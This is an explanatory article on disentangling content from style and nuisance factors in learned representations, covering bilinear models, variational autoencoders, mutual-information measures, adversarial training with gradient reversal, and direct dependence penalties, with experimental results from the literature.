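# Separating content from style and nuisance factors in learned representations by adversarial training

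## Content, style and nuisance factors, and how shared information is measured

An image of a handwritten digit shows which digit it is and how the writer forms digits. A recording of a spoken sentence carries both the words and the speaker's voice. Software that sorts letters by postcode needs the digit but not the slant of the pen, and dictation software needs the words, whoever speaks them. Researchers who work on separating content from style try to train neural networks to separate the information a task needs from the rest of the input.

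A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its code (many papers write "representation", "latent code" or "embedding"). Content means the factors of the input that the task needs. A nuisance factor, such as handwriting, lighting or the speaker's voice, changes the input but should not change the answer. Designers usually call such a factor style when they want to keep it in a separate code. Most of the work described here trains the network against an adversary, a second network that learns to detect the nuisance factor in the code.

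Whether a factor in a recording counts as content or nuisance depends on the task. For speech recognition, the words are content and the speaker is a nuisance factor. When a bank checks a caller's identity by voice, the roles are reversed. Speech also has more than two factors. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, list the speaker's gender, age and accent, the intonation, and the words. Intonation matters little for a bare transcript, but a great deal for telling whether "you're leaving" was a question.

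### An early formulation

The words "style" and "content" entered this literature with Tenenbaum and Freeman's short conference paper *Separating Style and Content* (1996). They expanded it into *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models* (2000), which uses the two words for any two independent factors behind a set of observations. They define style as the factor that takes new values when the system is in use, and content as the factor with a fixed set of classes. When someone says a familiar word in an unfamiliar accent, for example, the word is content and the accent is style. Where both factors take new values, they call the labels arbitrary. They also model one set of face photographs twice, once with head pose as style and once with the person as style.

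Their model represents each observation y, a list of pixel values or sound measurements, as a product y = A·b, where the vector b depends only on the content and the matrix A only on the style. The model is bilinear because y is a linear function of either factor when the other is held fixed. Since style and content are multiplied rather than added, an accent can change each vowel in its own way instead of shifting every vowel by the same amount.

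Tenenbaum and Freeman tested the bilinear model on recordings of 15 speakers of British English, each saying 11 vowels six times. They used eight speakers for training and seven for testing. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new sound the label of the most similar training sound, got 56% of the vowels right, against about 9% by chance. For a new speaker, estimating the bilinear model's matrix A requires the vowel labels, and finding the labels requires A, so the program alternates between guessing the labels and fitting A to them. It reached 75.8% when given which test sounds came from the same speaker, and 69.8% without that information. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with methods that ignore the speaker, the best of which reached 61.7% with its settings tuned as favourably as possible. The gain was also uneven across speakers. When Tenenbaum and Freeman held out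 each of the 15 speakers in turn, nearest neighbour always did better on one of them.

The bilinear model improved vowel recognition by building a description of the speaker and using it to interpret the vowels, rather than discarding information about the speaker.

### Encoders, decoders and autoencoders

Neural networks replace the fixed matrix product with learned functions. An encoder network turns an input x into a code z, and a decoder network rebuilds x from z. Together they form an autoencoder, trained to make the rebuilt input match the original. The code is usually much shorter than the input, so the encoder has to keep the information that matters most for rebuilding x.

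An ordinary autoencoder can scatter its codes anywhere. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, keeps them in order. For each input its encoder produces a small cloud of possible codes, described by a mean and a spread, and the decoder works from a random draw out of that cloud. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

E[−log p(x|z)] + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

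The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder, given z, assigns low probability to the true input. In the second term, q(z|x) is the cloud for the input x, and p(z) is the prior, a simple, fixed distribution that is usually a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The second term therefore penalises clouds that differ from the prior, which also limits how much information a code can hold about its input. If the penalty fell to zero for every input, all inputs would have the same cloud, and the code would contain no information about which input it came from. Training therefore balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the clouds close to the prior.

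Methods for separating style from content reuse both parts of the design. The encoder can produce two codes instead of one, and the decoder can take its content from one input and its style from another. Mathieu and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their decoder combined the identity of the digit in one image with the handwriting in a second. They point out that the two-term loss does not ensure this separation, because all the information about an image could pass through the handwriting code while the decoder makes no use of the other code. Their model therefore uses an adversary to keep the digit's identity out of the handwriting code.

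### Discarding a factor, or keeping it elsewhere

Separating factors can mean learning an invariant code that removes the nuisance factor, or learning a set of disentangled codes that keep both content and style, each in its own part. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) distinguish these goals by the information they preserve. Invariant features are by definition less sensitive to some kinds of variation, which is desirable if that variation is irrelevant to the task.

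They recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. It is often hard to know beforehand which factors a task will need, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks that need different ones. Mathieu and colleagues add that some uses need every factor. For example, a speech synthesiser that puts one person's words into another person's voice cannot work from a code that has discarded information about the voice.

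The advice fits less well when the goal is to remove information. A face recognition system stores a code for each enrolled person, and these codes can reveal gender and ethnicity to anyone who steals them, even though the network was not trained to predict either. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Moving ethnicity into a separate part of the stored code would only make it easier for a thief to extract, so the method uses disentanglement to produce an invariant code. During training, the model splits the face code in two and rebuilds it from both halves. Afterwards, the system stores only the half meant to be free of the attribute.

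With or without disentangling, the content code should be free of the nuisance factor. Disentangling also requires the style code to hold what the content code leaves out. Checking that the content code is free of the nuisance factor requires a measure of how much information about that factor a code contains.

### Entropy and mutual information

The standard measure goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Let s be the nuisance factor, say the identity of the speaker, and z the content code. The entropy of s is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the code:

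H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely speakers has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. The conditional entropy H(s|z) is the uncertainty about s that remains, on average, once z is known. Mutual information is the difference:

I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s|z)

Suppose the eight speakers are four men and four women, and the code reveals only the speaker's sex. Four candidates remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, down from 3, so the code contains 1 bit of information about the speaker. Seeing the code never increases the uncertainty on average, and mutual information is zero exactly when code and speaker are statistically independent. This follows from an equivalent definition of I(z;s) as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of z and s and the distribution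 they would have if they were independent.

Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally often and one symbol in a hundred received wrong. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting the 10 errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If half the symbols are wrong, the rate is zero rather than 500 bits a second, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

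Researchers can't compute I(z;s) directly for a trained network, because that would require the full probability distribution of a code that may have hundreds of dimensions. Instead, they freeze the encoder and train a probe, a new classifier that predicts s from the codes. Leakage is the information about the nuisance factor that a probe can recover from the content code. Probe performance is measured as accuracy, which a short calculation converts to bits when the factor has two equally likely values.

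Here H(s) is 1 bit. Let the probe be wrong on a fraction e of new inputs. Someone who sees the probe's guess needs one more fact to know s for certain, namely whether the guess is right. The uncertainty of that fact is

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e)

so the guess leaves at most H₂(e) bits of uncertainty about s, and shares at least 1 − H₂(e) bits with it. This is the two-valued case of Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, set out along with the other step the argument needs, the data processing inequality. The probe computes its guess from the code alone, and no computation on the code can add information about s that the code lacked. Hence

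I(z;s) ≥ 1 − H₂(e)

If a probe is right 84% of the time, e is 0.16 and H₂(e) is about 0.63, so the code holds at least 0.37 bits about the nuisance factor. If the probe is right 56% of the time, the bound is only 0.01 bits. The probe's edge over guessing is about six times smaller, down from 34 percentage points to 6, but the bound is about 35 times smaller. Detecting a small edge also requires a large test set, because on 100 inputs, guessing gets 56 or more right about one time in seven.

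The result is a lower bound, for two reasons. The first is that accuracy does not determine information, even for the best possible probe. One code might allow s to be guessed with 84% accuracy on every input, which amounts to 0.37 bits. Another might determine s exactly for 68% of inputs and carry no information about it for the other 32%, where half the guesses are still right. Its overall accuracy is also 84%, but it holds 0.68 bits. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reproduces the proof, for the two-valued case, that a given amount of information fixes only a range of accuracies.

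In practice, the weakness of the probe matters more. Öztürk and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to predict gender from the same unaltered face codes. Accuracy, averaged over the two genders, was 65.1% for a linear classifier and 95.8% for a neural network with four hidden layers. For a population half male and half female, those figures give lower bounds on the shared information of about 0.07 and 0.75 bits. Testing only the linear classifier would have missed most of the gender information in the codes. A probe at chance gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any code, however much gender information it contains.

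Zero leakage is sometimes impossible in principle without losing content. Anyone can write any digit, so a code could in theory capture the digit perfectly and contain nothing about the handwriting. In face recognition, however, the content is the person's identity, and each person has a fixed gender label. Öztürk and colleagues show that a code that identifies everyone without error therefore also determines the label, so H(s|z) is zero. Removing gender from such a code must lower recognition accuracy.

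### What separation is for

People accept such drawbacks, and the work of training an extra network, in the hope of three benefits. The first is better results on new data. If one writer produced most of the sevens in a training set, a network may learn to recognise that writer's handwriting instead of the digit, a spurious correlation that fails on other people's writing. The second is less bias, since a decision based on a code that contains no information about gender could not depend on gender. The third is easier interpretation, with each part of the code representing one recognisable factor. Researchers disagree about how to achieve this separation. Some train the encoder against an adversary. Others measure the statistical dependence between the code and the nuisance factor and penalise it directly, which avoids training an adversary. A third group argues that independence alone, however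 achieved, cannot determine which factors a code separates, and that this also requires labels, paired examples or assumptions about the data.

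## The case for training against an adversary

A change of lighting moves the shadows in a photograph of a face, puts highlights on the nose and forehead, and hides detail on the dark side. An engineer can correct the overall brightness, but the edge of a shadow still shows where the light came from. Supporters of adversarial training argue that it is impossible to list every such trace in advance, and unnecessary. A second network, trained to identify the lighting from the encoder's output, will come to rely on whichever traces reveal it, and the encoder can then learn to remove them.

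Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, add that engineers who build an invariance into a network's structure need a new structure for every new nuisance factor. Another option is to penalise a statistical distance between the codes of different groups, but many such distances compare only two groups at a time. A pairwise penalty needs 10 comparisons for five lighting conditions and 499,500 for 1,000 speakers, whereas a single adversary with 1,000 outputs covers all the speakers. Any fixed test is also difficult to use because the codes have many dimensions and their distribution keeps changing while the encoder learns. An adversary that trains alongside the encoder can follow those changes.

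The adversary can predict the nuisance factor from a code, compare a content code with a style code, or evaluate outputs that a decoder builds from swapped codes. The choice depends largely on which labels the designers have.

### Predicting the nuisance factor from the code

Xie and colleagues train two networks alongside the encoder. A predictor M estimates the target y, such as a person's identity, from the code z. The adversary D estimates the nuisance factor s, such as the lighting, from the same z. Training looks for

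min over Enc and M, max over D, of E[ γ log D(s|z) − log M(y|z) ], where z = Enc(x, s)

Here D(s|z) is the probability the adversary assigns to the true value of the nuisance factor, and M(y|z) is the probability the predictor assigns to the true target. The term −log M(y|z) is the ordinary prediction loss, which the encoder and predictor are both trained to lower. The term γ log D(s|z) increases as the adversary gets better at predicting s, so the adversary is trained to raise it and the encoder to lower it. The coefficient γ sets how much hiding s counts relative to predicting y.

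The encoder receives s as well as the input x, even though its output should hide s, because s helps it undo the factor's effects. If s indicates that a photograph is dark, the encoder can brighten it. In translation, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so the encoder needs the language as an input to produce a code that no longer depends on the language. The system therefore needs the value of s for every new input, which is easy to get for the language of a text and harder for the lighting in a photograph.

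### Gradient reversal

The adversary is trained to lower a loss that the encoder is trained to raise, but standard training software lowers one loss for all weights at once. Designers can alternate between updating the adversary with the encoder fixed and updating the encoder with the adversary fixed. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, update both networks in a single pass. Their nuisance factor is the domain an image comes from. Images from the source domain, such as computer-generated house numbers, have labels, while images from the target domain, such as photographs of real house numbers, do not.

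For each weight in a neural network, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these gradients layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary.

On the way forward, the layer passes the code on unchanged, so the adversary reads exactly what the label predictor reads. The predictor's errors on source images give a loss L_y, and the adversary's errors on images from both domains give a loss L_d. On the way back, the adversary's own weights receive the ordinary gradient of L_d, and the adversary improves. When that gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ before it goes on to the encoder. An encoder weight θ therefore changes according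 to

θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ )

where μ is the step size. Suppose that for one weight the gradient of the label loss is 0.5 and that of the adversary's loss is 0.2. Ordinary training on both losses would add them to 0.7, and the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. With the reversal layer and λ = 1, the sum is 0.3. The weight still moves in the direction that improves label prediction, but less far, because the same move would also help the adversary.

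Early in training, the adversary is poor and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start λ at 0 and raise it along the curve 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p goes from 0 to 1 over training. λ reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 halfway through. To choose settings without labels from the target domain, they monitor the error on source labels and the adversary's error, because adaptation tended to succeed when the first was low and the second was high.

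In one of Ganin and Lempitsky's tests, a network trained on MNIST digits got 57.5% right on MNIST-M, which shows the same digits blended over patches of colour photographs. With gradient reversal it reached 81.5% without using any MNIST-M labels. A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images reached 98.9%, so adversarial training closed a little over half of the gap. The method failed to adapt from MNIST to photographed house numbers, but Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no other method that had succeeded at this without target labels.

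These are results from 2014 on small images, but the layer is still in use. It has no weights and takes only a few lines of code, which probably helped it spread. *LeCellModel* (2026) uses it to keep information about the laboratory batch out of codes for gene-expression data. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) applies it to a network that scores how well a generated sound clip fits its caption, to remove information about which AI model made the clip. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it to remove information about which dataset a recording came from. *AccLock* (2026), which identifies people by heartbeat signals from an earpiece, uses an adversary to remove the wearer's identity from the nuisance features. Other uses include time-series forecasting, in *Bi-level Heterogeneous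 Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), and scoring job applicants, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026).

In *LeCellModel*, removing the adversary lowers the total score on scIB, a benchmark for combining cell data from different laboratories, by 0.09 to 0.20, with the largest drop in the part of the score that concerns batches. The model also uses two extra devices to keep adversarial training stable, so the adversary takes more work than the "few lines of code" needed for the layer itself.

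### What the adversary's loss measures

Hiding s from one particular network is not the same as removing it from the code. A short calculation connects the two. Hold the encoder fixed, and let q(s|z) be the probabilities that the adversary gives to the values of s. Its average loss is

E[−log q(s|z)] = H(s|z) + E[ KL( p(s|z) ‖ q(s|z) ) ]

where p(s|z) stands for the true probabilities given the code. The divergence on the right vanishes only when q equals p, so the best possible adversary outputs the true probabilities and has a loss of exactly H(s|z). The encoder cannot change H(s), the other term in the mutual information H(s) − H(s|z). Every bit by which the encoder raises the best adversary's loss is a bit less information about s in the code. When the loss reaches H(s), there is none left.

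Xie and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their three networks. With the best adversary and the best predictor in place, the encoder minimises

H(y|z) − γ H(s|z)

which means being as certain as possible about the target and as uncertain as possible about the nuisance factor. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

A real adversary falls short of the best one, and its loss is then larger than H(s|z). Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, work with the inequality that results:

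I(z;s) ≥ H(s) − (the adversary's loss)

With eight equally likely speakers, H(s) is 3 bits. If an adversary's average loss is 2 bits, the code holds at least 1 bit of information about the speaker. A loss of 3 bits, like a probe at chance, doesn't show whether the code holds any. Training can reduce the lower bound by removing the information or by storing it in a form that the adversary cannot use.

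The theory behind Ganin and Lempitsky's method offers a partial answer. It concerns a classifier that learns on the source domain and works on the target domain. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it says

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence is the largest difference between the two sets of codes that any classifier from a chosen family can detect. β is large if no single classifier in the family does well on both domains. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) estimates the divergence as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. The estimate is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. For the guarantee to hold, the adversary's family must include every classifier the label predictor could become.

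This condition is much weaker than zero mutual information. Roughly, the adversary must detect the differences that the predictor could act on, and other differences do no harm. That is enough for people who control the predictor, but it doesn't protect a stolen face representation, because a thief can run any classifier on it.

Wang and colleagues tested their objective on MNIST, where they wanted the code to describe the handwriting but not the digit, the reverse of the usual goal. The digit could be predicted from an ordinary variational autoencoder's code with 97.1% accuracy. They then gave the decoder the digit label as a separate input, which in principle makes the digit redundant in the code. Accuracy fell only to 84.1%, or to 75.1% when the encoder received the label too. When they added an adversary and raised its weight, accuracy approached chance, and the model fit the data almost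 as well. These accuracies come from the adversary rather than from a new classifier trained on the codes, so they may understate how much information about the digit remained.

In the same experiment, censoring the code quickly ruined the generated images when the decoder was not given the label. The decoder needs the digit's identity to generate the right image, and without the label, its only source is the code, where the adversary removes that information.

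### When the nuisance factor helps to predict the target

The two terms in H(y|z) − γ H(s|z) need not conflict. If a photographer uses every lamp for every person, lighting carries no information about who is in the picture, so the encoder can keep the identity and discard the lighting completely. Xie and colleagues call this a win-win equilibrium, where equilibrium means that none of the three networks can do better by changing alone. With enough capacity, the best solution is then the same for every value of γ.

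Xie and colleagues use the term "competing equilibrium" for the case where s helps to predict y. Suppose s and y each have two equally common values and agree 90% of the time. Then y carries 0.53 bits of information about s, and any code that determines y exactly must contain at least that much information about s. The encoder therefore cannot be both fully accurate and fully invariant to s, and γ sets how much of each it gives up. One of their experiments, predicting credit ratings while hiding gender, is an example.

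Their test of the harmless case uses Extended Yale B, a set of face photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions. They trained on 190 photographs, one of each person in each condition, and tested on 1,096 others. The predictor identified the person correctly in 89% of the test photographs. The best earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, which penalises a statistical distance between codes from different lighting conditions, reached 85%. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 78% on the unprocessed images.

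The codes still contained information about the lighting. A classifier identified the lighting condition correctly for 96% of the original images and 57% of the codes, while guessing among the five equally common conditions would give 20%. The result for the variational fair autoencoder's codes was also 57%, so the adversary's four-point lead cannot come from removing more of the lighting information, at least as far as that classifier could measure. This was an early experiment, with a one-layer encoder, 190 training images and no separate data for choosing the settings.

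Xie and colleagues' translation experiment is larger and more informative about the adversary, because it includes a run without one. The model translates French and German into English and is trained on about 387,000 sentence pairs. The nuisance factor is the source language. Each source language has its own encoder, both encoders feed a single decoder, and the adversary is trained to identify the language from the code. Scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

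| System | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 35.2 | 27.3 |
| One model, shared encoder, no adversary | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Separate encoders with adversary | 36.1 | 28.1 |
| Separate encoders without adversary | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| Shared encoder with adversary | 35.4 | 27.7 |

Without the adversary, the score falls by 0.8 points in French and 0.5 in German, and the system does slightly worse than the one with a shared encoder. The gain therefore does not come from the second encoder's additional weights. The adversary also does not help when both languages share an encoder, which fits the argument that an encoder needs access to s to remove it. The differences are small, and Xie and colleagues report no spread across training runs. They also found that the adversary had to be strong. The version that worked processes the code of a sentence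 position by position, and simpler feedforward networks did not work.

### Telling matched codes from shuffled ones

An adversary that predicts the nuisance factor needs labels for it, and nobody has labels for every aspect of a person's handwriting. If the encoder produces a style code v alongside the content code z, the adversary can instead test whether the two codes are dependent, which requires no such labels. It receives matched pairs, in which z and v come from the same input, and shuffled pairs, in which v comes from a different input chosen at random. The adversary estimates the probability D that a pair is matched, and the encoder learns to make matched pairs indistinguishable from shuffled ones.

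Matched pairs occur with the joint probability p(z,v). Shuffled pairs occur with the probability p(z)p(v), because shuffling breaks any link between the codes. If the adversary sees equally many of each, its best possible output is

D(z,v) = p(z,v) / ( p(z,v) + p(z)p(v) )

If a perfect adversary can do no better than chance, it outputs 1/2 for every pair (z,v). Then p(z,v) = p(z)p(v), which means that the codes are independent.

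The discriminator's output D also measures how far the codes are from independence. The ratio D/(1−D) equals p(z,v)/(p(z)p(v)), and the average logarithm of that ratio over matched pairs is the mutual information I(z;v). *CLEAR* (2025) describes how to use this average to estimate the information shared by style and content codes. Shuffling takes almost no computation, since it only requires shifting one set of codes by one place within a training batch.

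Suppose both codes reveal which of ten equally common digits an image shows, and have nothing else in common. Matched pairs always agree on the digit, and shuffled pairs agree one time in ten, so for a pair that agrees, the ratio is 10 and the adversary's best output is 10/11. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.3 bits, the whole entropy of the digit. As before, a weak adversary can output 1/2 even when the codes are far from independent.

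Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation*, start from pairs of images that have something in common, such as the same digit in two colour schemes. They first train a shared code by maximising the information that one image's code carries about the other image. The images share only the digit, so storing the colours would not increase this information. They then freeze the shared code and train an exclusive code to supply whatever is missing, while an adversary compares matched and shuffled pairs of the two codes to minimise the information they share. The system has no decoder. They used an adversary because training diverged when they tried to minimise information with the same estimator they use to maximise it.

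A probe identified the background colour from the shared code 8.2% of the time, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing among 12 colours, and from the exclusive code 99.99% of the time. The digit could be recovered from the shared code in 94.5% of cases and from the exclusive code in 13.2%, slightly above the 10% expected by chance. The separation was less clean on scans of real handwriting, where the shared code should contain the writer's identity and the exclusive code the word. The writer could still be identified from the exclusive code in 10.8% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance, and the word in only 20.9%.

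The adversary's weight also had to be chosen carefully. Without an adversary, the exclusive code contained information about the shared attributes, but when the weight was too high, the code began to lose the attributes it was supposed to keep.

*Adversarial Disentanglement with Grouped Observations* (Nemeth, 2020) uses groups of images that share content, such as several views of the same chair, with no other labels. The method it improves on merges the content codes of a group into one and gives each image its own style code. Merging keeps style out of the content code, but content can still enter the style codes. Nemeth's adversary receives an image and a style code, which comes from either another image in the same group or an image in a different group. If style codes contain only style, the adversary cannot distinguish the two cases. The adversary never receives the image's own style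 code, because it would then penalise that code for describing style as well as content.

With groups of two chairs, a probe recognised the chair from the style code in 74.5% of cases without the adversary and in 8.6% with it. Recognition from the content code rose from 76.3% to 93.8%. On photographs of faces, recognition from the style code fell from 27.5% to 6.8%, and recognition from the content code rose from 21.4% to 39.0%. The style codes still contain some content, since chance is below 1% in both tests, which involve 150 chairs and 500 people. The adversary also made rebuilt images less accurate, especially for faces.

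Nemeth also tried a heavier general penalty on how much the style code can store. On MNIST, this penalty could reduce the accuracy of recognizing the digit from the style code to 30.9%, compared with 41.2% for the adversary. But it raised the reconstruction error from about 75 to 107, while the adversary raised it only to 78. Unlike an adversary aimed at the content, which leaves most of the style in place, a general penalty discards style along with content.

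*The Devil Is in the Leakage* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hairdressing system that shows a customer with the hairstyle from someone else's photograph. The hairstyle code should not encode that person's face. An adversary receives a hairstyle code and an identity code, taken either from the same person or from a random one, and judges whether they match. Li and colleagues train the hairstyle code to bring the adversary's output to 0.5 rather than to make it wrong, because an adversary that is reliably wrong about matched pairs can still tell them apart, and reversing its answers would recover the link.

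Adding this adversary raised a score for the likeness of the customer's face from 0.76 to 0.80, but it did little about a different leak. The system first removes the customer's own hair from the photograph, which leaves faint traces. It used these traces to redraw something close to the old hairstyle in 37.9% of cases without the adversary and 35.2% with it. A separate loss aimed at the traces reduced the figure to 10.3%. As supporters of adversarial training promise, nobody had to list the kinds of identity information to be removed from the hairstyle code, but people did have to decide to apply the adversary to that code.

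### Judging outputs rebuilt from swapped codes

Mathieu and colleagues place the adversary after the decoder. They have labels for class, such as which person a photograph shows, but not for pose or lighting.

The adversary is meant to prevent the shortcut described earlier, in which the style code carries everything and the decoder ignores the content code. Swapping the content codes of two images from the same class does not reveal this problem, because such a decoder rebuilds the images just as well after the swap. Style labels would solve it, because one could exchange the style codes of two people in the same pose and require each rebuilt image to match its original. Without those labels, exchanging style codes produces an image that is not in the data, so there is no original to compare it with. Mathieu and colleagues therefore use an adversary to evaluate the image.

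Each round of training takes three images. A and A′ belong to the same class, and B belongs to another.

1. The encoder computes a content code and a style code for each image.
2. The decoder rebuilds A from A's style code twice, once with A's own content code and once with that of A′. Both results should match A.
3. The decoder combines A's style code with B's content code. The adversary, which also receives B's class label, estimates whether the result is a real image of that class. The encoder and decoder change so as to raise this estimate, while the adversary stays fixed.
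4. The decoder combines B's content code with a style code drawn at random from the prior, and the adversary judges the result in the same way.
5. The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the adversary learns to accept the real image B and to reject the combination of A's style with B's content.

The exchange in step 2 keeps the details of a particular image out of the content code, because the content code of A′ must also work for A. Step 3 blocks the shortcut of taking the class from A's style code, because the result would look like A's class and the adversary would reject it as an image of B's class.

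Mathieu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the class, or a related label, from each code. The network's error should be close to chance for a good style code and low for a good content code. The errors on test images were as follows:

| Images | Error from style code | Error by chance | Error from content code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites (video-game characters) | 59.8% | 60.7% | 5.2% |
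| NORB (toys) | 79.9% | 80.0% | 13.5% |
| Extended Yale B (faces) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.08% |

This small probe could recover almost nothing from the style codes. With the content codes, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task. The exception is NORB, where the error from the content code was 2.6% on training images and 13.5% on test images. The training images show only 25 toys, and the test images show 25 different ones. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that the method needs training examples that cover the full range of both content and style. They describe their images as rather constrained. The experiment dates from 2016 and is now mainly of historical interest.

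Wang and colleagues also use class labels to remove content from a style code, but their adversary takes the code itself as input and needs neither triples of images nor swaps. They consider it much simpler to train. Unlike theirs, an adversary that receives only images can detect information in the style code only if the decoder uses it. The decoder may correctly take the digit from the content code and the colour from the style code even when each code also contains a copy of what belongs in the other.

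Sanchez and colleagues found such a leak in a 2018 model by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, which translates images between two colour schemes. The model's exclusive code controlled the colours of the generated images, as intended. Yet a probe could read the background colour from the shared code in 99.6% of cases and the digit from the exclusive code in 71.6%, even though the model was trained with gradient reversal. These unused copies of the information may not matter for editing images, but they do matter to anyone who passes the codes on to another classifier.

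The shortcut still occurs. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) reports a swap test on a model with separate content and style codes for MNIST. The test combines the content code of one digit with the style code of a different digit, and a separate classifier identifies the digit in the output. In 96.5% of swaps, the classifier identified the digit that had supplied the style. These combinations are further from the decoder's training data than swaps within one digit, which could explain part of the effect. But when the style code moved gradually from one taken from the same digit to one taken from a different digit, the output changed digit just over a third of the way along, well before the combination became as unusual as a full swap between digits.

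## The case for penalising dependence directly

An adversary's loss gives a lower bound on the information that a code holds about the nuisance factor. Adversarial training pushes that bound down, but the bound can fall without the information falling. Reducing the information requires an upper bound, which the information can never exceed. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound and argue that adversarial training is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Other researchers estimate the dependence between two codes, or between a code and a label, and add the estimate to the training loss as a penalty.

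### An upper bound that needs no adversary

Moyer and colleagues' encoder, unlike Xie and colleagues', receives only the input x, so the nuisance factor s is necessary only during training.

The derivation starts from the information that the code z holds about x and s together. One can count it in either order, first x and then whatever s adds, or first s and then whatever x adds:

I(z;x) + I(z;s|x) = I(z;s) + I(z;x|s)

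Once x is fixed, only the encoder's random noise still affects z, so s adds nothing and I(z;s|x) is zero. That leaves

I(z;s) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|s)

The last term is the uncertainty about x that z removes for someone who already knows s, which is H(x|s) − H(x|z,s). Hence

I(z;s) = I(z;x) − H(x|s) + H(x|z,s)

Nobody can compute H(x|z,s) for real images, but a decoder p(x|z,s) that rebuilds x from the code and the label has an average loss of at least H(x|z,s), for the same reason that an adversary's loss is at least H(s|z). Substituting the decoder's loss can only make the right-hand side larger:

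I(z;s) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|s) + E[−log p(x|z,s)]

I(z;x) equals the average over inputs of KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ), where q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for one input and q(z) is the average of these distributions over all inputs. H(x|s) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. The penalty is therefore a compression term plus a reconstruction error.

A weak adversary underestimates how much a representation leaks about the nuisance factor s. A direct penalty can instead use a decoder to compute an upper bound on the leak, so a weak decoder overestimates the leak. The encoder cannot lower this bound by storing s in a form the decoder fails to read. But the bound includes H(x|s), which is unknown for real data, so researchers can lower the bound without learning how far above zero it is. They still need a probe to check the result.

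A small example shows why giving the decoder the label removes the label from the code. Suppose recordings differ only in which of eight speakers is talking and which of four words is spoken, and all combinations are equally common. The speaker accounts for 3 bits and the word for 2. If the speaker is the nuisance factor s, H(x|s) is 2 bits.

| The code stores | I(z;x) | Decoder's loss, given the speaker | Bound on I(z;s) |
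|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and word | 5 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Word only | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Speaker only | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Storing the speaker adds 3 bits to the compression term and does not reduce the information the decoder lacks, because the decoder already has the speaker label. Storing the word adds 2 bits and reduces the missing information by 2 bits. Without the label, storing the speaker would also reduce the missing information, by 3 bits. The first two columns of numbers would then add up to 5 in every row, and there would be no incentive to remove the speaker.

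The penalty is also zero for an empty code, so the rest of the training loss has to keep the word in. For a variational autoencoder with prior p(z), Moyer and colleagues minimise the average of

KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + λ KL( q(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) − (1+λ) log p(x|z,s)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary variational autoencoder whose decoder receives the label, which in Wang and colleagues' test left the digit largely readable from the code. The extra terms increase the pressure. If the goal is to predict a target y, a third network predicts y from z, and the decoder remains as part of the penalty.

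The mixture q(z) is hard to compute, so Moyer and colleagues replace the divergence from q(z) with the average divergence between the distributions of two encoded inputs, which has an exact formula when those distributions are Gaussian. This average is never smaller than the original divergence, so the bound still holds. A few matrix operations can compute the divergences for all 16,384 pairs in a batch of 128 inputs.

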